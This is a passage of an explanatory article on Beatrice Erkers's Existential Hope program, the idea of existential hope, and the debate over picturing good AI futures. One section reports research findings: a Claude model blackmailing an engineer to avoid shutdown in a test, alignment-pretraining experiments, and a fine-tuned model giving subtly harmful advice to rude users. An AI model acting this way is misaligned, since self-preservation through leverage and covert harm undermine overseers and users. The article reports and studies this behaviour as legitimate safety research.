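# Beatrice Erkers and the Existential Hope program: the case for picturing good futures with AI

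## Who Beatrice Erkers is and what the Existential Hope program does

Beatrice Erkers directs Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute program that encourages people to work out what a good long-term future with advanced technology might look like and how to reach it. She co-hosts the program's podcast with Allison Duettmann, the institute's chief executive. The Foresight Institute is a research nonprofit in San Francisco. According to Podbean, Christine Peterson, K. Eric Drexler and James C. Bennett founded it in 1986, at first to support nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It now gives grants, prizes and fellowships in fields including AI, neurotechnology and research on aging.

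Erkers has a bachelor's degree in comparative literature and a master's in the history of science and ideas, both from Uppsala University in Sweden. According to an earlier version of the Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* page, she worked at a publishing house and in communication at Foresight. In an interview with Bill Burke, Audible's *Beatrice Erkers Describes Her Work at the Foresight Institute*, she said she had decided against a PhD because she wanted her work to have a more positive effect on the world. After an internship, she found the Foresight job through 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact.

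By early 2023 she was both Foresight's chief of operations and its Existential Hope director, according to the workshop report *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023). Karolina Eklöw now holds the operations post, and the staff list on the Foresight Institute's *About* page lists Erkers only as Program Director, Existential Hope. The program is a small operation inside a small institute. Only one other person on the staff list, a communications specialist, has the program in their job title.

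### The idea behind the name

An existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys humanity or most of the value its future could have. An asteroid strike that wiped out intelligent life is a clear example, but other cases are harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), both then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came up with the phrase "existential hope" while trying to classify such cases in their four-page paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The program later adopted the phrase.

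They start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, as anything that ends the existence of our descendants. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent all rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage happened much earlier, when the regime made itself impossible to remove.

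The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, had already offered a broader definition that covers both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Under this definition, the catastrophe occurs when the regime rises, which seems right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story slightly so that humanity keeps a small chance of escape. If the regime's rise counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was never permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the sort of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent.

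They argue that potential isn't all-or-nothing, so they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. "Value" here means whatever people care about, which the definition leaves open.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which there is much more expected value than before, the opposite of a catastrophe understood as a large fall in expected value. They call the chance of such an event an existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" by joining the Greek *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. He used it for the unexpected turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale.

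Suppose only two futures are possible, a good one worth 100 and a failed one worth 0, and the good one has a 50% chance. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50. An event that raises the chance of the good future to 80% raises the expected value to 0.8 × 100 = 80. Under the definition, that event is a eucatastrophe even if nobody is better off yet, because it improved the odds of the good future.

On the same scale, if the regime's takeover leaves humanity a one-in-ten chance of getting back to where it stood, and life under the regime is worth nothing, expected value drops from 50 to 5. If that chance disappears, expected value drops to 0, and this is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 50, which is a eucatastrophe even though humanity has only recovered what it had before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't quantify "much more" or "a large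 fraction", so borderline cases remain a matter of judgment.

Their real-world example is the origin of life, after which the expected value of the Earth's future may have become far larger. They add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. A development that was bound to happen adds nothing, because the earlier expectation already included it. Passing a "great filter" also qualifies. The economist Robin Hanson uses this term for a step so improbable that it would stop most planets from ever producing an advanced civilization. If the chance of passing such a filter is 1%, a future worth 100 has an expected value of 1 beforehand and 100 afterwards, assuming no further obstacles.

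Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that in one way the term "eucatastrophe" adds nothing. Bostrom measures outcomes against the best future humanity could reach, so on his definition failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. They reply that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, "a missed eucatastrophe" is a clearer description than "a catastrophe lasting billions of years". They also think the two words distinguish two kinds of work already under way. Some people try to avert specific threats, while others try to bring about a world that is well prepared for whatever comes.

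The philosopher Hilary Greaves later examined the definition, particularly its use of "expected value", more closely in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves uses evidential ones, the probabilities that someone's evidence supports. She suggests "imaging" these probabilities on the event, which roughly means asking how things would go if it happened. Asking instead what one would conclude on learning that the event had happened gives the wrong answer for events that are merely good news. For example, a message from an ancient alien civilization might make human survival look likelier without doing anything to secure it. Greaves also suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that Bostrom's kind of definition and the expected-value kind are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

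Erkers and her colleagues use the vocabulary more loosely. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, which introduces the program's newsletter, describes existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, it is a chance that exists whether or not anyone believes in it. Erkers told Burke in the Audible interview that hope is "optimism with a plan", and gave penicillin as an example of a eucatastrophe. Penicillin did enormous good, but under the strict definition it is a eucatastrophe only if it greatly improved the prospects of humanity's whole future. The looser sense is easier to explain to a general audience, but it includes most large medical advances.

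### From a website to a program

Existential Hope began as a website. Moore (2018) introduced ExistentialHope.com as a new project that August on ClearerThinking.org, a site about decision-making, and named Duettmann as its founder. The site had 24 pages of links and reading lists, kept as Google Docs that anyone could comment on. Topics ranged from AI to life extension to effective altruism (the movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence). One page collected existentialist philosophy, including Nietzsche and Sartre, as a play on the site's name. The site also covered disasters from the start, with a page on nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats.

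Some years later the Foresight Institute rebuilt the site as a hub for people and organizations working toward good long-term futures. In the newsletter announcing the change, it promised a monthly "Hope Drop" with a podcast episode, a news digest, digital art for sale as NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item), and "bounties", small prizes for written answers to a prompt. Christine Peterson, the first podcast guest, suggested that reviving a dog after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature) would give people existential hope. The first bounty offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a description of a day on which this happened. The second offered the same sum for a better word than "eucatastrophe", because many listeners mistook it for an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe".

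Duettmann created the Existential Hope site. Moore credited her with it, as did Ariel Conn, host of the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), when Duettmann was still a researcher and program coordinator at Foresight. Duettmann and Erkers repeat the credit in their 2023 report. The Foresight Institute's current staff page, *Beatrice Erkers*, lists Erkers as "Co-founder and Director" of the program rather than the site. It seems most likely that Duettmann started the site alone and that she and Erkers later built the podcast, prizes and events around it.

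The two of them chaired Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on February 27, 2023. In *Existential Hope Day*, the organizers had announced it as a chance to map both risks and possibilities. Toby Ord and Robin Hanson were among the thirteen speakers. In a workshop, participants practiced worldbuilding, which means describing a possible future society in enough detail that others can examine its workings and conflicts. In one of the six resulting sketches, "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia", clean energy and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, have brought material abundance. AI also mediates between communities that people join because of shared values.

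The sketches in Duettmann and Erkers are brief and describe good futures much better than they describe how to reach them, perhaps because they came from a one-day workshop. "Epistemic Revolution" imagines people learning far faster with AI's help. It identifies the danger that a few people will end up managing the AI, but offers no mechanism for preventing that. "Good Singularity" lists early signs of progress to watch for within ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, but it doesn't explain how to bring them about either.

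In February 2024 the program and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a hackathon on designing institutions that could guide the development of AI. According to the episode about it on Foresight Institute Radio's *Existential Hope*, the winning team was the Flourishing Foundation, which wants new norms for consumer technology built on powerful AI. The program then did more worldbuilding, including a challenge set in 2045 whose winners appeared on Foresight Institute Radio's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. It has since added an online course and AI Pathways, two scenarios that Erkers presented on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). The scenarios are partly about how much people should leave to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human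 direction.

### Podcast, fellowships and prizes

Those earlier episodes aired on Foresight Institute Radio. The program's interviews now have their own feed, the Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, where Duettmann and Erkers talk with scientists, company founders and philosophers. Episodes from early 2026 include one on whether the whole world could reach Swiss living standards by 2100, one with the neuroscientist David Eagleman on AI and human relationships, and one on what AI could do for farmed animals.

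Existential Hope is also one of the tracks in the institute's one-year fellowship for people early in their careers. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page gives the number of fellows as seven a year and names several, including Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote a series of essays on better futures with the philosopher William MacAskill. The institute's *Foresight Fellowship* lists the benefits as introductions to mentors and funders, paid travel to a workshop and a conference, and quarterly career advice. The institute requires no minimum amount of work in return, so the fellowship is a way of backing people, and it would be hard to trace any particular result to it.

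The prizes are now much larger than the 0.15 ether bounties. On September 24, 2025, the forum user elte (2025), in *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, announced a competition for short, memorable images of good futures, on the grounds that most familiar images of the future are dystopian. The program ran it again in 2026 with the same prize and a deadline of November 1. Existential Hope's published rules allowed images, videos under two minutes and short texts, and let entrants use AI tools but not paid advertising. The criteria included accuracy as well as optimism, so an entry had to show something possible. Erkers's team draws up the shortlist and the Foresight community votes on the winner, so the winning entry reflects the tastes of people already close to the institute and may not be the one most likely to spread among strangers.

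### Audience and funding

In 2026, the program reported over 17,000 subscribers on the page for its newsletter, the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. This is the clearest figure for the program's reach, but subscribers may not read the emails. Existential Hope published twelve posts between April 13 and June 18, 2026. Soon afterwards, the most popular had 38 likes and most had fewer than ten. These counts understate the readership, since most newsletter readers never press a like button, but they don't suggest a mass audience. Five of the twelve posts promoted podcast episodes. Four belonged to an essay series whose contributors include the Foresight fellows Mahlaqua Mila Noor, on fertility, and Alex Plesa, on aging. Another announced a second $10,000 competition, for maps of AI futures worth building.

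The Foresight Institute lists BBC Future, Big Think and The San Francisco Standard among the outlets that have featured Erkers's work. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1,000,000 for Foresight in July 2023. Its grant notice, the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), highlights the Existential Hope project but doesn't give its share of the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists $485,000 to expand the program and bring in more participants and perspectives from around the world. The funder also co-hosted the 2024 hackathon and interviewed Erkers on its podcast. Its renewed support is good evidence that an organization familiar with the work values it, but weaker evidence of how widely the work is known elsewhere.

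## Does picturing good futures help? The case and the objections

Erkers and Duettmann have argued for hope in short pieces: event announcements, podcast introductions and interviews. Their argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

They start by arguing that people think a great deal about threats to human existence and little about what to aim for instead. This claim appears in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day*, the page for the workshop they chaired. It is an empirical claim, but the support for it is mostly anecdotal. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes positive visions as "in short supply". In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the same institute recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator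 in it". Whether positive visions are scarce depends largely on what one counts. Films about AI tend to be dark, but technology companies spend heavily on advertising the benefits of their products. Detailed accounts of how a whole society might work well with AI do seem scarce.

The workshop page continues, "we cannot create what we cannot imagine." Taken literally, this is false, though it is more plausible for planned projects than for discoveries. Penicillin, Erkers's own example of a eucatastrophe, involved both. Alexander Fleming discovered it by accident when he noticed that mold had killed the bacteria on a dish. Turning the mold into a drug that factories could make in bulk then took years of work by people who knew what they wanted.

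A shared aim is also supposed to help people coordinate. The Foresight Institute says the program's purpose is to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures". This too is an empirical claim, and a shared picture could help or hinder coordination. It might help scientists, funders and officials who never meet to choose compatible steps, but detail also gives people more to disagree about. Most people would welcome "a good future with AI", but fewer would agree on a version that specifies who owns the machines.

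Another argument for picturing good futures is that it motivates people. In *A Vision of Existential Hope for the New Year*, Erkers and Duettmann ask what would happen if people reimagined the future from hope instead of fear, and they want more people to commit to building a better one. In her interview with Bill Burke on Audible, Erkers said her optimism was influenced by Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who used statistics to show overlooked progress. McKee, in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, goes further and blames dystopian culture for despair among the young. He credits the Moon landings with drawing record numbers of students into science and engineering, but Apollo also brought government money and jobs, so the example doesn't show how much of the effect came from an inspiring story.

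Research on health messages offers a more controlled comparison. Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) pooled 94 studies and found that messages about the benefits of a healthy habit prompted more preventive behavior, such as exercise, than messages about the harms of neglecting it. The effect was small (a correlation of about 0.08). A reader can also start exercising the same day, which isn't true of building a good future with AI.

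Finally, Erkers and Duettmann present hopeful visions as a complement to work on risk. Their workshop invited people to map "both risks and possibilities". The two kinds of work are compatible in principle, but people and money are limited. A talented person who spends a year on worldbuilding doesn't spend it testing AI systems. The program's team is small, though, so it takes little away from work on risk.

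### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

A detailed ideal can do harm if people treat it as the final destination. SJ Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who wrote a book also called *Existential Hope*, raised this objection on the program's podcast in February 2026. According to the Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard thinks that aiming for a "happy ever after" state might be dangerous and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. Someone who believes a perfect society is achievable can justify almost any sacrifice to achieve it, and has little reason to let later generations change it.

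The Foresight Institute lists two less rigid aims among the episode's topics. Protopia, a word coined by the writer Kevin Kelly, is a society that keeps getting somewhat better. Viatopia, a term the philosopher William MacAskill uses, is a society that is likely to reach a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be.

The protopian and viatopian standards can lead to different judgments. Suppose a government hands its army, police and tax offices to AI systems that obey only the head of state, and then rules well for thirty years. Incomes rise, diseases disappear, and each decade is better than the last. This meets the protopian standard, but by the viatopian standard things went wrong at the start, because citizens can no longer remove a bad successor. Gradual improvement works best when mistakes show up early and people can undo them. Some decisions about AI may lead to mistakes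 that show up late or can't be undone, and for those viatopia seems the better guide.

Anyone who aims for conditions that keep a very good future likely still has to decide what those conditions are. Spreading power widely and keeping the ability to correct mistakes are plausible candidates, but they are hard to turn into a memorable image. Entrants in a meme contest could show a child cured of a disease much more easily than a working appeals court.

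Erkers and Duettmann can answer the charge of utopianism by pointing out that they ask for many futures and have never proposed a single blueprint. The 2023 workshop alone produced six sketches. This is a fairly good answer, although six sketches from one workshop in San Francisco may share blind spots.

### Optimism and destructive power

A picture of a good future shows what people would gain if things went well, but not how likely that is or what someone else could do with the same technology. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who spoke at Existential Hope Day, argues this as a sympathetic insider in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). The essay grew out of a personal crisis, during which he considered taking his book on neural networks offline.

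Nielsen reasons that as people understand the world more deeply, they build more powerful technologies, which give individuals and small groups more capacity to help and to harm. He asks whether the capacity to harm will ever become large enough to end civilization. He fears a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but scientists once accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far deadlier, which raised the worry that a similar change might work on smallpox.

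Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could bring such recipes sooner. It could also become a threat itself. Nielsen doesn't think obedience would solve the problem, since a perfectly obedient system could still help a dictator or a doomsday cult do enormous damage. He thinks the main issue is how much power the system gives its user or itself.

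Under the expected-value definition of existential hope, humanity's prospects can get worse even as every picture of the good future looks better. In the earlier example, a good future worth 100 had a 50% chance, giving an expected value of 50. If a new technology raised that future's worth to 150 but cut its chance to 30%, the expected value would fall to 0.3 × 150 = 45.

Nielsen believes people will probably discover recipes for ruin if current institutions continue, but he acknowledges that he doesn't argue for this in detail. He gives three reasons why a detailed argument is hard to make. A route to disaster that people can already describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find, a convincing warning would lead people to avert the danger, and anyone who found a route would hesitate to publish it. These are good reasons, but they also make his view hard to refute.

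The best reply for the hopeful side comes from the essay itself. Whether a technology is ruinous depends partly on what already exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that has immunity, and long-range missiles matter less if a working missile shield comes first. So the order in which people build things matters, and a picture of a well-defended world could help them choose it. Choosing the order wouldn't help with what Nielsen calls "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against in any environment, and the only protection from them may be to hold back the research that leads to them. To answer Nielsen, people who present a hopeful vision therefore need to name at least one technology they would forgo.

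### When fantasies replace effort

Hope might also reduce people's effort. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting success from enjoying a fantasy of it, though people often call both optimism. Oettingen and Wadden (1991) followed 25 obese women through a year-long weight-loss program. At the outset, the women rated their chances of success and described how they imagined various weight-related situations turning out. Those who expected to succeed lost about 26 pounds more than those who doubted it, but those with the most positive fantasies lost about 24 pounds less than those who pictured things more negatively.

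That was a small study, and it measured fantasies the women already had. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) induced fantasies in experiments. Afterwards, volunteers who had indulged in a positive fantasy had lower systolic blood pressure, used as a measure of energy, than volunteers who had imagined the future more critically. One explanation is that a pleasant fantasy gives people some of the satisfaction of success before they have succeeded.

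Oettingen's remedy, "mental contrasting", pairs the wish with its obstacles. In the standard experiment, people name a goal, then list good things about reaching it and obstacles in the way. One group alternates between writing about a good outcome and writing about an obstacle. A second group writes only about good outcomes, and a third only about obstacles. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) found that commitment depended on how likely people thought they were to succeed only in the alternating group. In that group, people who expected to succeed committed strongly and acted sooner, while people with low expectations let the goal go. The technique therefore directs effort toward goals that people think they can reach, rather than raising everyone's effort.

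Erkers's "optimism with a plan" is closer to mental contrasting than to fantasy, since she told Burke, in the interview on Audible, that hope includes an awareness of obstacles. Backcasting, which the program teaches, also begins with the wish, but participants are then asked for steps rather than obstacles. They could list the step "Countries agree to inspect each other's AI data centers by 2032" without mentioning the obstacle that the countries with the most data centers don't trust foreign inspectors. Backcasting resembles mental contrasting only if participants have to write down such obstacles too.

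Even then, Oettingen's results apply only loosely to worldbuilding workshops, because she studied personal goals. A dieter has some control over what she eats, but a workshop participant has almost none over an arms treaty, and an honest look at her chances might lead her to give up. The results are a reason to be careful about how these exercises are run, but they can't settle whether the exercises work.

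A role-playing game can make players run into obstacles instead of listing them. Zoë Brammer and Ankur Vora, who lead strategic foresight at Google DeepMind, described their game about science in 2030 on the podcast in 2026. Scientists and policymakers are among the players, and the game lasts seven hours. It centers on "middle powers" such as the UK, Germany and Singapore instead of the US and China. According to the Foresight Institute, players met unexpected trade-offs, discovered how fragile public trust in science funding is, and found the game more informative than any policy brief.

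That last finding is only the opinion of people who had spent most of a day playing. It would be stronger evidence if another group had spent the same seven hours reading and discussing briefs, and someone had then tested what both groups had learned. The result about public trust is also weaker than it sounds, because it came from a simulation whose designers chose the rules. It's a reasonable hypothesis about real voters that a survey could test.

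### Does dark fiction teach AI to misbehave?

The newest argument for hopeful stories is about their effect on AI systems, not on human psychology. The Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* summarizes the view of Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions, that AI systems learn how to behave from dystopian science fiction. His evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and that researchers traced this to its training data. Existential Hope announced the episode in June 2026 under the headline "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way".

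Diamandis's remedy is the Future Vision XPRIZE, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, described as a prize for films with AI as the hero instead of the villain. He wants the new stories to become training data for AI, but he also intends them for human audiences. He thinks science fiction helped inspire inventions from the submarine to the smartphone. The Foresight Institute has offered to put entrants in touch with scientists.

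#### What Anthropic found

The blackmail took place in a test for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which researchers put models in fictional situations and removed every ethical way for them to achieve their goals. At the time, the researchers knew of no such behavior in real use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations and settled mainly on gaps in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the test the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They think that, without relevant training, the model responded to the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on patterns from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In a related test, the model did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

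The link to science fiction is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from such stories, but they didn't trace the behavior to particular texts. Anthropic is blunter in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), primarily blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Both explanations could be right, since dark stories could have supplied the behavior and the training gap could have let it through. But if so, a company can fix the problem by closing the gap, even if novelists and filmmakers keep producing the same kinds of stories.

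Training models on hopeful fiction significantly reduced misbehavior, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The team used AI-written stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. A larger mixture of these stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Another method did better with less text. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments, each about three-quarters of an English word) cut the average rate across three tests from 22% to close to zero.

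The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the original test. Stories can't fully explain those scores, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test itself. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

#### Experiments that varied the stories

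A cleaner test is to train several models from scratch and vary only the text about AI in their training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using small models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

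The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. One set of questions came from articles and another from textbooks, and the artificial documents covered only the situations in the article set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the result on the article questions after further training as a chat assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

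| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | After assistant training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect, even in situations the documents hadn't covered. Bad examples had a weaker and less consistent effect. They made no difference on the textbook questions, and after assistant training the model that had read them did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because it's easier to train a model out of behavior it already represents clearly. But when the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished assistant did worse than the ordinary one, at about 42%. The effect of bad examples therefore depends on when they're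 added, and the simple version of Diamandis's claim doesn't fit all of the results.

Tice and colleagues also tried hopeful fiction, the closest test of his remedy. One set contained 5,219 rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special label. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, and the researchers called the results negative. They suggest that too much of fiction is plot and scenery, and that small models may not be able to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes choices. The targeted documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions.

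Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because they narrated the AI's reasons for acting well, or because its models were more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what such stories need to contain. Neither study used films or novels made by people.

AI models may also pick up behavior from human characters. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without such stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Models also picked up more from characters who resembled the assistant, for instance by being helpful and polite. If that holds for ordinary training, a film with a noble robot and a spiteful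 human adviser could teach a model to act like the adviser.

The case for picturing good futures doesn't require people to stop writing about AI risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers filtering "AI doom" text out of training data, but warns that this could make models less useful for safety research. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked far better than removing AI discussion. That supports Erkers and Duettmann's view that hopeful visions can accompany warnings.

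This is a weaker reason to fund a film prize. The smallest set of stories that Anthropic reported using was written by a model and came to 14 million tokens, more than 400 feature screenplays' worth at roughly 30,000 tokens each. Reviews and fan discussion of a hit film would generate much more text than its script, but nobody can count on a prizewinner becoming a hit. AI companies that want hopeful training data can produce it themselves, so the better reason to fund these films is their possible effect on human viewers.

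## How the program builds futures: worldbuilding and the two AI scenarios

Worldbuilding is meant to test whether an imagined society could work, so participants have to supply details that a film can leave out, such as who runs the courts and who pays for the hospitals. They choose a date, describe daily life and institutions in that year, name the conflicts that remain, and then work backwards to the present.

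"Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia" is one of the six sketches from the 2023 workshop. In it, AI mediates between communities that people choose to join. The name comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The sketch is short, so the details below are invented to show what each step would add.

Suppose that in 2045 one community bans AI tutors for children, and its neighbor uses them from infancy. The participants would have to decide who wrote the mediator's rules, who pays for it, and whether a community can reject its rulings. They would also need a conflict, such as a fourteen-year-old who wants to move next door for the tutors when her parents object. She didn't choose her community as the adults did, and any ruling will leave somebody worse off. So the promise in the sketch's name fails in a fairly ordinary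 family dispute, and a one-paragraph description of a utopia hides this kind of problem.

Working backwards, both communities will accept a ruling in 2045 only if they can appeal against it, so they need a court of appeal by about 2042. Setting one up requires a treaty, perhaps by 2038, and nobody would sign it unless AI mediators had already done well in smaller disputes. A city could start now by using them for noise complaints. The chain gives people something to try, but the future it leads to is fragile. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴).

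Students in the program's free online course write scenarios set in 2035, while an earlier worldbuilding challenge used 2045. The nearer date constrains them much more, since a new power station or a constitutional amendment can easily take ten years. Foresight Institute made the course with the Future of Life Institute and introduces it in *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, each module has a short video, suggested reading and an assignment in which students build part of their own scenario. The lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. The course is mainly for newcomers, especially people outside technical fields. The forum account elteerkers, which posts for the program, told readers already familiar with AI risk that the course probably wouldn't teach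 them new concepts.

### AI Pathways

The program's most developed piece of worldbuilding is AI Pathways, which it launched in August 2025. Erkers and Linda Petrini wrote two scenarios, one about Tool AI and one about d/acc (decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration). Both run to 2035 and are meant as starting points for criticism, not predictions. The Foresight Institute chose these two because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail, while much discussion of AI's future concerns AGI, short timelines or centralized control.

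Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts, then revised the scenarios over several rounds of feedback. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* lists thirteen contributors to each scenario and states that they do not necessarily endorse the result. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope", and the economist Anton Korinek contributed to the Tool AI scenario.

The project also published questions about milestones in each scenario on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. That contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. Forecasts can test only part of what the scenarios are for, because a milestone that forecasters think is unlikely may still be worth pursuing.

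The physicist Anthony Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI scenario, heads the Future of Life Institute and co-founded Metaculus, according to his biography at Clearer Thinking. The institute lists AI Pathways among the sub-projects of its work on positive futures. Five of the 26 contributors, including Aguirre, are listed with the institute, Metaculus or Foresight itself.

The Future of Life Institute has also paid for much of the program. Besides the two larger grants, it recommended $290,000 in October 2023 for Existential Hope and another Foresight program, Tech Tree. Its *2025 grants* lists the grant to expand Existential Hope, so that grant dates from the same year as AI Pathways. None of the grant notices mentions the scenarios, and it isn't clear who paid for them.

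These ties affect how much weight to give the project's own checks, though they don't make the scenarios wrong. After the launch, the program asked Aguirre on its podcast to stress-test the Tool AI scenario, including its incentives, its approach to liability and whether anyone could make it happen. He knows the subject well, but he is also one of Tool AI's best-known advocates, and someone who builds agents for a living would have challenged the scenario more.

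### The Tool AI scenario

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. LessWrong's *Tool AI* gives his example, Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. People have usually applied the term to a very general intelligence that works this way. Petrini and Erkers explore a more restrictive idea, that narrow systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI without anyone building AGI.

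Limited autonomy is a matter of degree. One program might flag a bad clause in a contract, and another might draft an email objecting to it. A third might send the email once a lawyer approves, and a fourth might negotiate for a week and report back. The first is plainly a tool and the last an agent, but a law restricting agents would have to draw a line somewhere between them.

Aguirre's answer is to look at combinations of traits. His essay *Keep The Future Human* defines Tool AI as AI that people can control and use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), he worries about a system that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. A program that predicts protein shapes can far outperform any human chemist at that task and do little else. Looking at combinations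 makes the line somewhat easier to draw, because regulators could allow great ability in one area while restricting systems that combine great ability with autonomy and generality.

The route to 2035 begins when developers and governments choose to scale up tools instead of agents. The benefits would include faster scientific progress, with people still making the important judgments. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), her September interview about the project, describes the pathway as putting human oversight and democratic control first. It also presents safety and speed as a trade-off. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every AI treatment plan will treat people more slowly than one that doesn't, and if the AI is good, the delay will leave some patients worse off.

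#### Dividends for citizens

Tools can still replace a lot of paid work, so the scenario includes national and regional funds that pay citizens dividends from shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. Petrini and Erkers call this "universal basic capital". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* uses that term for the government giving people their own assets, and treats sovereign wealth funds, which the government owns, separately. The difference matters politically because a government can cut the dividend from its own fund in a bad year, but would have to confiscate citizens' shares to take away the income from them.

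The funds would also have to be very large. If shares pay out 4% of their value each year, an annual dividend of $10,000 per person requires $250,000 of shares for each person. For a country of ten million people, that comes to $2.5 trillion. A smaller fund could still help, and Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would remain a problem in their scenario.

One reader of the launch post liked the funds because they would give people income and influence even without a wage. The reader was more optimistic about poverty and expected automating office work to raise demand for physical labor, at least until robots could do that too. That could happen, but former office workers would compete for physical jobs, which would push wages down.

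#### How much support it has

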